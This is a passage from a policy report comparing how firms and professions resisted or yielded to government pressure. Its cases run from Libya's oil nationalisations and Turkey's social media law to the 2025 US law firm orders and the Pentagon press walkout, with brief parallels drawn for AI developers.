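By then another part of the US government was undermining the plan for joint talks. Iran and Saudi Arabia refused to negotiate alongside Libya and promised to keep to a separate Gulf deal for five years, whatever Libya won. On 19 January, a US envoy, Irwin, recommended that Washington urge the companies to accept this offer (*Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)*, 1971). He thought that insisting on joint talks was uniting the moderate producers with Libya, and that an early Gulf settlement might restrain the Libyans.

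The companies held separate talks in Tehran and Tripoli. In Tehran, the Gulf countries demanded 54 cents more a barrel and the companies offered 15. On 14 February they agreed on 30 cents, rising to 50 by 1975. In Tripoli, Libyan officials ignored the companies' joint negotiator, called in their representatives one at a time, and won a rise of at least 76 cents. Henry Schuler, Hunt's negotiator, who had objected to each concession, told the Senate subcommittee in 1974 that the companies "backed off, and were seen to back off".

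The oil companies could afford to make concessions. Petrini reports that the Tehran and Tripoli agreements raised the prices of refined products in Europe by 50% to 100%, so consumers paid for most of what the producing countries gained. A company that can pass the cost of a concession on to its customers has little reason to take risks to avoid it.

### The agreement in use

The companies first used their insurance after Libya nationalised BP's half of the Sarir oilfield on 7 December 1971. Libya was retaliating for Britain's failure to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Gulf. Hunt owned the other half of the field, and Libya told it to sell BP's share of the oil as well as its own. When Hunt refused, Libya expelled the company's staff from the field and halved its permitted production. The other companies then supplied both BP and Hunt with crude oil, as the agreement required.

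After Libya nationalized BP's concession, the company threatened to sue anyone who bought oil from it. In *British Request for US Support Regarding the Libyan Nationalization of British Petroleum*, Moore, Katz and Hillenbrand told the secretary of state that the department would support the US companies' request for another antitrust letter so that those companies could help BP. American embassies would also quietly ask allied governments to discourage purchases. The three officials doubted that any of this would recover the field, but they hoped it would make other countries hesitate before following Libya's example.

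In October 1972 Libya demanded half of Hunt's own share. It had just got those terms from the Italian company ENI, which had not been invited to the New York talks. Hunt refused again. *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon* predicted that the other companies would support Hunt, for different reasons. The small companies feared they would be next, while the large ones feared that low compensation in Libya would wreck the deal they had just negotiated in the Gulf.

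In March 1973, two of the independents told US officials that the agreement was "a form of insurance" and had allowed Hunt to "stand firm", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. By then Libya had blocked Hunt's exports, and on 11 June it nationalised everything the company had there. In August, Occidental accepted a 51% Libyan stake in its operations, and the independents in Oasis followed within days. On 1 September, Libya took 51% of nine more companies.

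Hunt held out for much longer than Occidental had in 1970, and the replacement oil probably helped. But the agreement covered only lost production, and the other companies couldn't replace a half-share in a field that Hunt said held 11 billion barrels. The promise of oil at cost was worth much less once Libya was willing to take the field itself.

The members' interests also differed too much. *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, from July 1973, described the majors as caring mostly about precedents for the Gulf, and the independents as having most at stake in Libya and wanting a deal. It suggested that Libya had nationalised Hunt largely to frighten the other independents into breaking ranks. Libya also had political motives, which an oil-sharing formula could have done little to address. Qadhafi presented the seizure as a blow against the United States.

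In 1975 Hunt sued the majors for at least $125 million before trebling, alleging that they had used the agreement to stop him from settling, so that Libyan oil wouldn't undercut their Gulf oil. Mulligan and one colleague upheld the dismissal of his claim that this had led to the nationalisation, because a US court could not examine why Libya had acted. They didn't decide whether Hunt was right about the majors, and his other antitrust claims survived. The majors did have the motive he described, and a rule that nobody settles alone can stop the company suffering most from limiting its losses. But Hunt's negotiator had been the strongest opponent of compromise in 1971, which makes it harder to believe that the majors stopped Hunt from settling.

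The public also had reason to be suspicious of the arrangement. Warren Clark, a State Department official, warned in 1973 that the antitrust letters had strengthened an international cartel, and that senators would be furious if his department kept the letters secret to protect the cartel. The department kept most of the documents classified anyway. The companies wanted secrecy because they feared retaliation, although an American diplomat in Tripoli reported that Libya already knew about the agreement.

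### Turkey breaks a parallel refusal

In July 2020, Turkey's parliament passed a law requiring any social network with more than a million daily users in the country to appoint a local representative, answer users' complaints within 48 hours and take steps to store Turkish users' data in Turkey. This was a general law rather than a threat aimed at one company. Officials argued that businesses with millions of Turkish users should answer to Turkish courts, and pointed out that Germany also required large networks to name someone who could receive legal papers. Human rights groups replied that Turkish courts often ordered the removal of political speech, and that a representative would give the state someone to punish.

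The rule took effect on 1 October. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok all missed the deadline, but they did not announce a joint position or promise to support each other. The penalties then rose in steps.

| Penalty | Date | Who gave way before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10 million lira (about $1.2 million) | 4 November 2020 | VKontakte, a Russian network, had complied early |
| Fine of 30 million lira (about $3.8 million) | 11 December 2020 | YouTube on 16 December; TikTok, LinkedIn and Dailymotion by mid-January; Facebook, with Instagram, on 18 January |
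| Ban on new advertising from Turkey | 19 January 2021, for Twitter, its video service Periscope, and Pinterest | Twitter on 19 March |
| Court-ordered cut in bandwidth of 50%, then up to 90% | Possible from April 2021 | |

The fines were trivial for companies of this size, and the law cancelled three-quarters of them for any company that complied. The later penalties were much more serious because an advertising ban would end a network's income in the country, and slowing it to a tenth of its usual speed would soon drive users away. Facebook agreed to comply the day before the advertising ban, and Twitter about a month before a court could slow its service.

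YouTube's decision made the other companies' position worse. Turkish advertisers who could no longer use Facebook could have moved their money to YouTube, so Facebook would have lost revenue to a competitor by refusing. Competition probably wasn't the whole explanation, since each company also had Turkish users it didn't want to abandon, and none could legally avoid the penalties while it stayed.

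Facebook said it would withdraw its representative if it was pressured over what it allowed on its platform, which put off resistance until leaving would be harder. In October 2022 Turkey's parliament tightened the law, so that a company could lose up to 90% of its bandwidth for withholding certain information from prosecutors. On the eve of the May 2023 elections, Twitter restricted some posts in Turkey. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the authorities would otherwise have slowed the whole service. Turkey had blocked and slowed social networks long before it required representatives, so the 2020 law alone can't explain that episode.

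### Britain keeps the power and postpones its use

Britain's Online Safety Bill would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, require services to use approved technology to find images of child sexual abuse, even in private messages. End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries a message from reading it, so an encrypted service would probably have to check messages on the user's phone before sending them. Ministers and children's charities argued that abusers should not have a place to avoid detection. The services answered that software able to search everyone's messages for one kind of content could later be used to search for others.

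Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, said in February 2023 that her service would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. In March Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said he would rather have Britain block the service, and noted that 98% of its users lived outside the country. On 17 April the leaders of seven competing services (WhatsApp, Signal, Viber, Threema, Wire, Element and Session) published an open letter asking the government to change the bill. Apple also objected in June.

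On 6 September, during the bill's last stage in the House of Lords, the minister Lord Parkinson said Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology had met minimum standards of accuracy. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and Whittaker welcomed it, but ministers insisted that their policy had not changed.

The bill became law on 26 October 2023 without an exemption for encrypted services. Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom order a service to scan private messages for child abuse material with accredited technology, or to use its best endeavours to develop such technology. A company that disobeys can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ministers must approve accuracy standards before Ofcom can require accredited technology. Ofcom consulted on these standards from December 2024 to March 2025. When the consultation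 closed, it had not ordered any encrypted service to scan messages, and none of the seven services had left the UK.

The joint stand probably contributed to the minister's statement, because millions of British voters use WhatsApp and would have blamed the government for losing it. But security researchers had also told ministers that no existing tool could scan encrypted messages without weakening everyone's privacy. The government would have faced that problem even if the companies had said nothing. It later demanded access to Apple's encrypted backups under a different law.

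### Why the outcomes differed

| | Libya, 1970–73 | Turkey, 2020–21 | Britain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Fifteen in the sharing agreement | About ten networks, acting separately | Seven in the open letter |
| Could the state replace them? | Largely: it could take the fields and find other buyers, though it needed foreign technicians | Partly: networks that complied could take users and advertisers from the rest | Hardly: no large encrypted rival offered to scan |
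| Did they share losses? | Yes, from 1971 | No | No |
| Single or continuing demand? | Repeated demands for money, then for ownership | One appointment, followed by continuing duties | A standing power that Ofcom can use later |
| Result | Companies delayed the seizures but lost control | The main networks complied within six months | Reassurance in words, with the power still in the Act |

The oil companies that shared losses did worse than the British group, which shared nothing, but this doesn't mean sharing was useless. The oil companies needed insurance because Libya was already hurting them, while the British services only had to say what they would do if Ofcom used its power. Nobody has tested whether all seven services would leave.

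The messaging services in Britain also had less reason to yield alone. If Viber had agreed to scan its users' messages, it would have lost the privacy it was selling, and users who cared about privacy would have moved to Signal. But a company could gain by yielding alone in Turkey, where it kept its advertisers, and in Libya, where it kept its oil. Anthropic's rivals could similarly gain by yielding alone in February 2026.

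The number of companies seems to matter less than how alike they are. Seven messaging services with the same product and objection found it easier to stay united than seven oil majors and a group of independents whose interests in the Gulf conflicted. But these are only three cases, and they differ in many other ways. A world oil shortage strengthened Libya's position, Turkey could enforce its law by slowing a website, and Britain wanted a technology that did not yet work.

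AI developers would find parts of the Libyan formula hard to copy. Oil from the Gulf could replace lost Libyan oil, but a developer that loses government contracts loses customers rather than supplies, so its rivals could compensate it only with money. The oil companies also had their own government's permission to cooperate against a foreign one. American developers threatened by Washington would have to seek that permission from the government threatening them.

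## What happened when US law firms and news organisations were pressed in 2025?

In 2025 the US government put pressure on law firms and news organisations, and the two groups responded very differently. Nine large law firms made deals with the White House, while four sued. When the Pentagon told reporters to accept new rules or lose their badges, 55 of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association refused. Lawyers and journalists both regard independence from the government as part of their job, so that alone does not explain why only the journalists stayed together.

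### One law firm at a time

Between 6 March and 9 April 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against five law firms. Each had taken on a case or hired a lawyer he objected to, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders*. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election. Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale had employed lawyers who investigated Trump's finances or Russian interference in that election. Susman Godfrey represented Dominion, a voting machine company, against people who falsely said it had rigged the 2020 election.

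The orders used much the same levers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), set out the version aimed at Susman, a firm of about 230 lawyers:

- Agencies had to suspend its employees' security clearances during a review.
- Government contractors had to disclose any business with Susman, and agencies had to try to end contracts on which anyone had hired it.
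- Agencies had to limit its employees' access to federal buildings and to officials.
- Agencies could not hire its employees without a waiver.

The rule on contractors was probably the most dangerous, because a client could protect its own government contracts by changing lawyers. Courthouse News reported that 21 of WilmerHale's 25 largest clients had federal contracts. Those clients brought in 30% of the firm's revenue in 2024, or nearly $500 million. The limits on access also mattered, since about a third of Susman's active cases were before federal courts and agencies.

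The administration did not contact Susman before issuing the order, so the firm had no chance to avoid it by making a concession. The order punished Susman and served as a threat to every other large firm, especially once Paul Weiss had shown that a firm could get relief by making concessions.

The government said the orders were within the president's powers. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, its lawyer argued that Trump was entitled to decide who holds security clearances and to have agencies investigate discrimination, according to AP (2026). The government also argued that the First Amendment does not protect a firm's business relationships, including which lawyers it hires (Reuters' *US appeals court questions Trump’s push to punish major law firms*, 2026).

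The point about discrimination had some substance. The Susman order cited a programme that offered awards and jobs only to "students of color", and such a restriction may well break civil rights law. But investigators would ordinarily have tested that claim before anyone imposed a penalty. The order also vaguely criticised the firm's election work, which no law forbade.

### Nine firms settle

Paul Weiss settled six days after Trump signed the order against it. The firm pledged $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported and made other concessions, and Trump revoked the order. Brad Karp, the firm's chairman, told staff that the order could have destroyed it. He had hoped other firms would come to its defence, but said some were trying to take its clients and lawyers.

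Eight more firms settled over the next three weeks, before Trump had issued any order against them: Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Kirkland & Ellis, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher, Latham & Watkins and Cadwalader. They pledged $100 million or $125 million each, bringing the total for all nine firms to about $940 million (Wehle 2026, *Big Law’s Billion-Dollar Capitulation*). Paul Weiss got the cheapest terms by settling first, although it was the only one of the nine with an order already in force. A hesitant firm could reasonably conclude that waiting would make a deal more expensive.

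When five firms settled on 11 April, they already had evidence that courts would help them. On 12 March a judge suspended most of the order against Perkins Coie, two days before Trump signed the one against Paul Weiss. On 28 March judges suspended the main parts of the orders against Jenner and WilmerHale. But even if a judge stopped agencies from enforcing an order, a client who wanted a merger approved could still worry about annoying the officials who would decide.

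That worry may explain some of the split between the firms. Several of the settling firms earn much of their money from corporate deals, which often need a regulator's approval. Susman is a trial firm that clients hire to fight in court. But the pattern isn't perfect, since WilmerHale and Perkins Coie also have large corporate practices.

### Four firms sue

Perkins Coie, Jenner, WilmerHale and Susman sued separately, and each got a temporary court order within six days of Trump's executive order against it. Between 2 May and 27 June, four different judges permanently blocked all four executive orders in full, and each judge found violations of the First Amendment. The WilmerHale judge also found that the order violated due process and interfered with the right to a lawyer, as Reason (2025) reported.

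Other lawyers supported them in court. By the time of the Susman ruling, 884 law firms had signed a joint amicus brief, and 366 former judges had signed another. But most of the biggest firms did not sign. The first version of the law firms' brief, filed in the Perkins Coie case in April, had just over 500 signatories, none of them among the country's 20 highest-earning firms. Two large Washington firms, Covington & Burling and Arnold & Porter, did sign, even though Trump had already targeted some of Covington's security clearances.

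A small firm with no federal contractors among its clients risked little by signing, while a large firm had more to lose and was more likely to be targeted by the next order. The number of signatures therefore overstates the profession's unity, because the firms whose support would have helped most were the least willing to sign.

The American Bar Association, which represents lawyers nationally, sued in June to challenge the orders as a single policy of intimidation. An association's lawsuit can protect firms that don't want to sue in their own names, but this one came after three of the four firms had won, and too late to influence the nine that settled.

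On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals, then changed its mind within a day without explaining why. The reversal followed news reports calling the move a major victory for the firms, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. A three-judge panel heard the case on 14 May and gave no date for a ruling. Reuters described the judges as sceptical of the government. One lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the government's best hopes were a dissent by Judge Neomi Rao or a ruling that revived the security clearance part of the orders. At the hearing, Rao had questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the dispute over clearances.

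### Was settling a mistake?

Settling led some lawyers to leave the firms. WHIO reported an "exodus of high-profile attorneys" at several of them. For example, four prominent litigators left Paul Weiss in May 2025 to start their own firm. There is less evidence that settling drove away clients. Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher to Jenner. The campaign group Demand Justice wrote in *Judges Strike Down Trump’s Unprecedented and ‘Unconstitutional’ Power Grab against Law Firms* that settling firms were losing clients more generally, but it gave no figures and was campaigning against them.

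The deals also cost the firms less than they first appeared to. Kirkland's lawyer said the firm had done nearly $12 million of free work for the administration by November 2026, less than a tenth of the $125 million it had pledged (CBS News, *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million*, 2026). The legal commentator David Lat said the deals had not worked out too badly for the firms (Masnick, *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, 2026).

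Lat also found that large firms were mostly absent from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. Their absence may benefit the government more than the free work does. It is hard to say how much the deals caused it, since firms that never settled could also have decided to keep quiet after seeing what happened to Perkins Coie.

Nobody has published figures that show whether settling or suing was better for business. The firms that sued took the greater risk, and several told the courts that the orders would effectively bankrupt them. They avoided this outcome because judges acted within days.

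### The Pentagon press corps leaves

In September 2025 the Pentagon told reporters to pledge to get approval before releasing information they had gathered there, even if it was unclassified, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Under a revised version issued in October, reporters could lose their credentials for soliciting or obtaining information that officials had not authorised for release, even if it was unclassified. They had until 14 October to sign.

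Hegseth wrote that "the people", not the press, run the Pentagon, and that reporters could no longer roam the halls of a secure building (quoted in JURIST's *Journalists turn in press badges following new Pentagon reporting requirements*, 2025). His spokesman, Sean Parnell, later said the policy was about protecting classified information and American lives (Armed Forces Press, 2026). A defence ministry has good reasons to control who walks around its headquarters. The free speech group FIRE, which opposes the policy, accepts in *Pete Hegseth wants the Pentagon press corps on a leash* that the department may set neutral security rules and protect classified material. The October rules went much further, because reporters spend most of their time asking officials for information that nobody has yet authorised for release.

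The New York Times and The Washington Post were among the first to reject the Pentagon's revised press policy. By the evening of 13 October Reuters, the Associated Press and the conservative Washington Times had joined them (TheWrap, *Washington Post, NYT and More Reject Trump’s Revised Pentagon Press Policy*). The next day Fox News, Hegseth's former employer, refused in a joint statement with ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC (CJR, *The Pentagon press corps is gone*). More statements appeared on social media in the hours before the deadline. On 15 October dozens of reporters handed in their badges and left.

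The Guardian's *US Judge Blocks Pentagon Restrictions On Press In New York Times Lawsuit* (2026) reported that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association, the right-wing cable network One America News, agreed to sign. Refusal was less uniform outside the association. Reporters from the Federalist and the Epoch Times signed, as did some smaller outlets, foreign media and freelancers, according to Washington Post findings cited in The Dissenter's *Media Refuse To Sign Up As Propagandists For Trump's Pentagon*.

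Those who refused lost their credentials and could no longer work full-time in the Pentagon, where reporters had been based since shortly after the Second World War. They kept covering the military from outside. The Pentagon gave credentials to a new group that included friendly outlets and influencers, and Parnell praised them as people who would get around "the lies of the mainstream media". The new group had few chances to question Hegseth, who did not appear at the briefing-room podium between late June 2025 and early March 2026.

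The near-unanimous refusal didn't make the Pentagon change its rules. It may have suited officials, who could fill the press room with people they preferred. By refusing to sign, the outlets kept their independence and avoided implying that they approved of the policy.

### The newspapers go to court

The New York Times sued the Pentagon in December 2025. On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the Pentagon's press credential policy violated the First and Fifth Amendments, and ordered it to give the paper's reporters their credentials back. He found that officials had designed the policy to discourage coverage they disliked.

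Three days later, the Pentagon issued new rules that moved the press workspace to an annex outside the building, required an escort for any visit inside, and replaced the ban on "soliciting" information with one on "intentionally encouraging, inducing, or requesting" it. Friedman blocked parts of these rules in April, but an appeals court let the Pentagon require escorts in the meantime. The Times filed a second lawsuit in May. In July the appeals court again kept the escort rule in place, by two votes to one (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). At a hearing on 16 November, one judge accused the department of having "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*, 2026).

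The Times has won most of its arguments before Friedman but still hasn't got its old access back. A government that loses in court can write a slightly different rule and make its opponent start again, which favours the side that can wait. A newspaper can report on the military from outside for years if it has to, but a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk may not be able to wait that long.

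Three other outlets got faster results in September 2026, when Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House for what he called unfair coverage. They sued jointly two days after losing their passes and three days later won a temporary order restoring their access (NPR, *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House*, 2026). The government told the court that their reporting had endangered national security, but the judge, a Trump appointee, doubted that this was the real reason for the ban. He granted a longer injunction in October, after more than 50 news organisations filed briefs in support (National Newspaper Association, 2026).

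### Nine universities and a compact

Universities faced a similar choice in the same month as the Pentagon reporters. On 1 October 2025 the administration offered nine of them a compact that promised better access to federal money in return for commitments such as freezing tuition for five years, capping foreign undergraduates at 15% and ignoring race and sex in admissions. The administration argued that taxpayers were entitled to expect something from institutions they fund. Seven of the nine had declined by 20 October, the date set for comments. MIT was first, on 10 October, followed by Brown, Pennsylvania, Southern California, Virginia, Dartmouth and Arizona. Vanderbilt offered feedback without a clear refusal, and the University of Texas at Austin had given no public answer by then. Yet Brown and Pennsylvania had made separate agreements with the government in July, when it was withholding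 their research money, and Virginia settled a federal investigation on its own five days after declining the compact.

### Why the press stayed together

| | Law firms | Pentagon press | University compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a rival profit from a refusal? | Yes, by taking clients and partners | Only a little | Possibly, through better access to grants |
| Cost of refusing | For WilmerHale, up to 30% of revenue | Badges and desks in the building | Loss of an offered advantage, and perhaps later penalties |
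| Did the demand conflict with professional principles? | Arguably | Plainly | Arguably |
| How the government asked | One firm at a time | Everyone at once | Nine at once |
| Public deadline | None in common | 14 October | 20 October, for comments |
| Result | Nine settled, four sued | 55 of 56 refused | Seven of nine declined |

Rivalry is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two professions. Clients can quickly move to another law firm, and Karp said rivals were trying to take his firm's clients, whereas Fox would not have gained many viewers by keeping its desk at the Pentagon after CNN left. But refusing was also much more expensive for law firms than for newspapers, so comparing the two professions can't show whether rivalry or cost mattered more. Karp's account suggests it was rivalry, although he was defending an unpopular decision when he gave it.

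Cost alone can't have decided whether a firm settled, because four of the five firms that received an order sued. The fifth settled, and the other eight settlements came from firms that had not received one. A firm with an order against it could ask a judge to block specific measures, whereas a firm that only feared an order had little to challenge in court, and a deal offered it certainty. The firms most willing to settle may also have done so early enough to avoid an order, which would make the targeted firms look braver than average.

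Journalists and lawyers both have professional codes, and lawyers' duties include loyalty to their clients and independent judgment, so having a code wasn't enough to unite the law firms. The two professions may have responded differently because the government asked them for different things. It asked reporters to sign a document that treated ordinary reporting as misconduct, whereas law firms could describe their free work as charity, since much of it was supposed to help groups such as veterans. We can't tell from these cases whether lawyers would have refused together if the White House had asked them to sign a promise never to sue it. Shared politics probably doesn't explain the journalists' refusal, because Fox, Newsmax and the Washington Times refused along with the New York Times and the Washington Post.

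Better evidence suggests that it matters whether the government asks everyone at once. In February 2025, Hegseth took away the Pentagon workspaces of a few outlets, including the Times and NBC, and gave some of the space to friendlier ones such as One America News. That month the White House also shut the Associated Press out of small press events because it kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico". Other outlets objected but kept their desks and went on attending. Eight months later they had the same professional code and much the same competitors, but they walked out together. Brown, Pennsylvania and Virginia followed the same pattern, settling when the government pressed them individually and refusing when it pressed several universities at once.

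These comparisons are still imperfect, because the demands changed along with the method. The universities that settled separately risked losing large sums they already had, while the compact mainly offered an advantage. The outlets that kept their desks in February had not been asked to sign anything. Separate treatment also doesn't always isolate the target. The three outlets banned from the White House received support, although filing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a press pass.

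Turkey's social media law also applied the same demand to every large network at once. Most of them refused at first and gave in as the penalties rose. Facing a demand at the same time may help a group of companies refuse at first, but they probably won't keep refusing together if it becomes expensive and a rival can take the business.

The effect of the public deadline is harder to isolate. In October 2025, every outlet had to state its position by the same date, and each could see which others had already refused. But the journalists also received identical demands at the same time, so the deadline may have added little. A public deadline for only one company does much less. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

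Many outlets also had a position before the Pentagon asked for one. Reuters cited its Trust Principles, which commit it to independent news. The Washington Examiner, in *Understanding the Pentagon’s dispute with the media* (2025), said that in other areas of its coverage it doesn't sign agreements with the people it covers. Editors who already followed such rules didn't have to invent a policy in a week, and they could guess fairly well what their competitors would do.

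## How does one company's practice become an industry norm?

An industry norm is a practice that most companies follow because they expect others to follow it and to object if anyone doesn't. It helps companies predict what their competitors will do, as existing newsroom rules helped editors when the Pentagon changed its press policy. Internet companies, nuclear operators and chemical makers have tried to create norms, with mixed results. Their experience suggests what AI developers could realistically expect of each other when a government threatens one of them.

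### Expectation, imitation and pressure

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how a practice can last without anyone enforcing it. Drivers keep to the right where they expect other drivers to, and nobody gains by switching sides alone. Such a convention is a stable outcome of a coordination problem like the assurance game, and Lewis argued that it depends on common knowledge of what everyone does.

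Many useful practices are more fragile, because people would sometimes gain by breaking them. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri argued that people follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect the same of them, perhaps with a penalty for refusing. Someone in a queue could reach the counter sooner by pushing in, but waits because everyone else is waiting and would complain. A norm of standing up to governments would have to work this way, since a company can profit when a rival refuses a government's demands.

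Neither account explains much about where a practice comes from. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described a life cycle of three stages: emergence, "norm cascades" and internalization. Campaigners for women's suffrage, for example, spent decades persuading the first few countries. Many others then followed quickly, and today hardly anyone debates women's right to vote. Finnemore and Sikkink thought a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. They were writing about states, so the fraction is at best a rough guide for companies.

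The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field grow alike, and gave three reasons:

- Imitation: a hospital that isn't sure how to organise a new department copies a famous hospital.
- Professional training: lawyers from the same few schools take the same contract clauses to different employers.
- Coercion: a powerful buyer or a state insists on the practice, as Hegseth did in January 2026 when he ordered "any lawful use" language into all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

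That order was also an attempt to create an industry norm, and the Pentagon had far more money than any group of campaigners.

### Telling users what the government asked for

In April 2010 Google began publishing the number of government demands it received for user data and content removal. US authorities made 3,580 requests for data in the second half of 2009, according to The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010). Google (2010) acknowledged that the vast majority of the data demands were valid and served real criminal investigations. It argued that publishing the numbers would lead to less censorship, and hoped other companies would do the same.

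A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, began rating other companies on whether they followed Google's practice. *Who Has Your Back?* (2011) gave large internet companies stars for practices that at least one of them already followed. Google published figures, and Twitter promised to tell users when the government sought their data, so EFF asked the rest to do both. It also gave stars for defending users in court and in Congress. No company earned all four stars at first. Courthouse News reported that only Sonic.net, an internet provider, earned all four in 2012. That July Twitter published its first report, which counted 679 requests from US authorities in six months (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Rating online transparency*).

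In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency. EFF had published *Who Has Your Back?* (2013) a few weeks earlier, and the next edition (Cardozo, Cohn and colleagues, 2014) came out the following May. The two editions allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Eight of the 26 companies in the 2014 edition were new to the list, so the middle column gives the fairer comparison.

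| | 2013, 18 companies | 2014, the same 18 | 2014, all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to notify users | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Published a transparency report | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Earned every star | 2 | 8 | 9 |

EFF replaced one of its six categories in 2014 and allowed narrow exceptions to the promise of notice, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable with earlier years' scores. The change was still large, with Apple going from one star to six.

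Cardozo and colleagues thought the companies were probably reacting to Snowden, whose documents suggested a close relationship between the companies and the agency. Customers' distrust gave every company the same reason to act at once. But the practice was already spreading before the leaks. EFF (2012) described the promise of notice as on its way to becoming an industry standard. The later count of 7 of 18 is a little over a third, roughly the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a cascade to start.

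The scorecard probably helped too, though EFF was not a neutral judge of its own campaign. In 2013 Google changed its policy to say that it would notify users "when appropriate", and EFF took away Google's half-star. Within a year Google removed the vague wording and got credit again. Snowden's disclosures could also explain that change, but EFF had pointed out in the scorecard exactly which phrase to fix.

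EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2015) reported that companies had almost universally adopted the practices EFF had thought ambitious in 2011, so EFF made its test harder. Phone companies lagged, and AT&T and Verizon were still among the lowest scorers in 2017, according to Gizmodo's *Which Companies Are Standing Up to Government Surveillance of Your Data?*.

Publishing a number takes little effort, which helps explain why the norm spread so fast. But the government controlled how much companies could disclose. By the spring of 2013 Google and Microsoft had published general figures on National Security Letters, which are secret FBI demands for user data. A year later the government still strictly limited what companies could report about national security requests. Yahoo fought the government for years in the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and could not tell anyone until July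 2013. A disclosure norm therefore tends not to cover the demands that governments most want to hide.

### What the promise of notice was worth in 2025 and 2026

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has recently tested that norm. It sent hundreds of subpoenas to companies such as Google, Meta and Reddit, some to identify people who tracked immigration agents or criticised the government online. Many were administrative subpoenas, which officials issue without asking a judge. The White House says the First Amendment does not protect threats or conspiracies to obstruct officers, and ICE says it follows the law. Reddit found most of the department's subpoenas routine but objected to three, which concerned 11 users, and the department withdrew those three.

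Meta's behaviour shows that the norm requires a company to give users notice and a chance to defend themselves, but not to go to court for them. In September 2025 ICE asked Meta to identify people who ran accounts about immigration enforcement in Pennsylvania. Meta replied that ICE lacked legal authority for the request, but then told the users it would hand over their data unless they went to court within 10 days. They went to court with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and ICE withdrew the request when it seemed likely to lose. EFF, which obtained the correspondence through a lawsuit, complained in August 2026 that companies had been largely absent from court. In 2017, by contrast, Twitter itself sued over a similar subpoena, and the Department of Homeland Security dropped it the next day.

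Google may have broken the norm. A foreign PhD student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest at Cornell University said that Google told him about an ICE subpoena only after it had handed over his data. In April 2026, complaints asked the attorneys general of California and New York to investigate Google for deceptive trade practices. Google replied that it notifies users unless a legal order forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, but did not say which exception applied, according to Android Authority's *Google defends its handling of user data after ICE subpoena* (2026). Even if a company breaks a published promise, users can cite it in a complaint. In February, EFF had asked ten large platforms to keep their promises to notify users, and to insist on a court order before obeying subpoenas from the Department of Homeland Security.

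By October 2026 the companies were resisting more, though quietly. Hindustan Times' *Tech Giants Ramp Up Resistance to ICE*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, said Google and Meta were delaying answers and challenging requests they considered too broad. The department often let a request expire when a company asked it to clarify. Google gave users more time to respond and opposed one subpoena in a North Carolina court. TikTok strengthened its promise to notify users in September.

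Executives were partly worried about users and staff, but they also expected Democrats to gain power in Congress and question them under oath about what they had handed over. Google's executives also feared that the administration would retaliate if they refused. The companies were following the norm more closely because they had begun to fear congressional Democrats as well as the administration.

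### A shared rulebook for government demands

Some of the same companies had agreed on more detailed rules years before. In the mid-2000s, Yahoo gave Chinese authorities account information that helped them jail a journalist, Shi Tao, and Google and Microsoft censored services in China. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* (2017) traces the group's origins to controversies like these. The group set out to create a global standard for how companies respond to government restrictions and demands, according to GNI's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023).

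Members should obey the applicable law and respect internationally recognised human rights. When the two conflict, the initiative relies mainly on procedure. A company should ask for the demand in writing, with its legal basis, and interpret it narrowly. If the demand seems too broad, the company should ask officials to change it and consider challenging it in court. This closely resembles the shared procedure in the list of common responses at the start of this report. Each company still decides for itself whether to comply, so a member may follow every step and still do exactly what the government asked.

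Independent assessors carry out two reviews of each member company, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*. One covers the company's policies and systems. The other covers how the company handled particular demands, and it matters more because a company can have an excellent policy and ignore it. The assessors write confidential reports, and a board that includes both companies and outsiders decides whether each company complies.

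The initiative published its first results, for the three founders, in January 2014, and Human Rights First (2014), which had a seat on the board, called this a major milestone. In the next round the board found all five companies compliant: Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo. But the test was fairly easy to pass, since "compliant" meant making good faith efforts to apply the principles and to improve over time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*.

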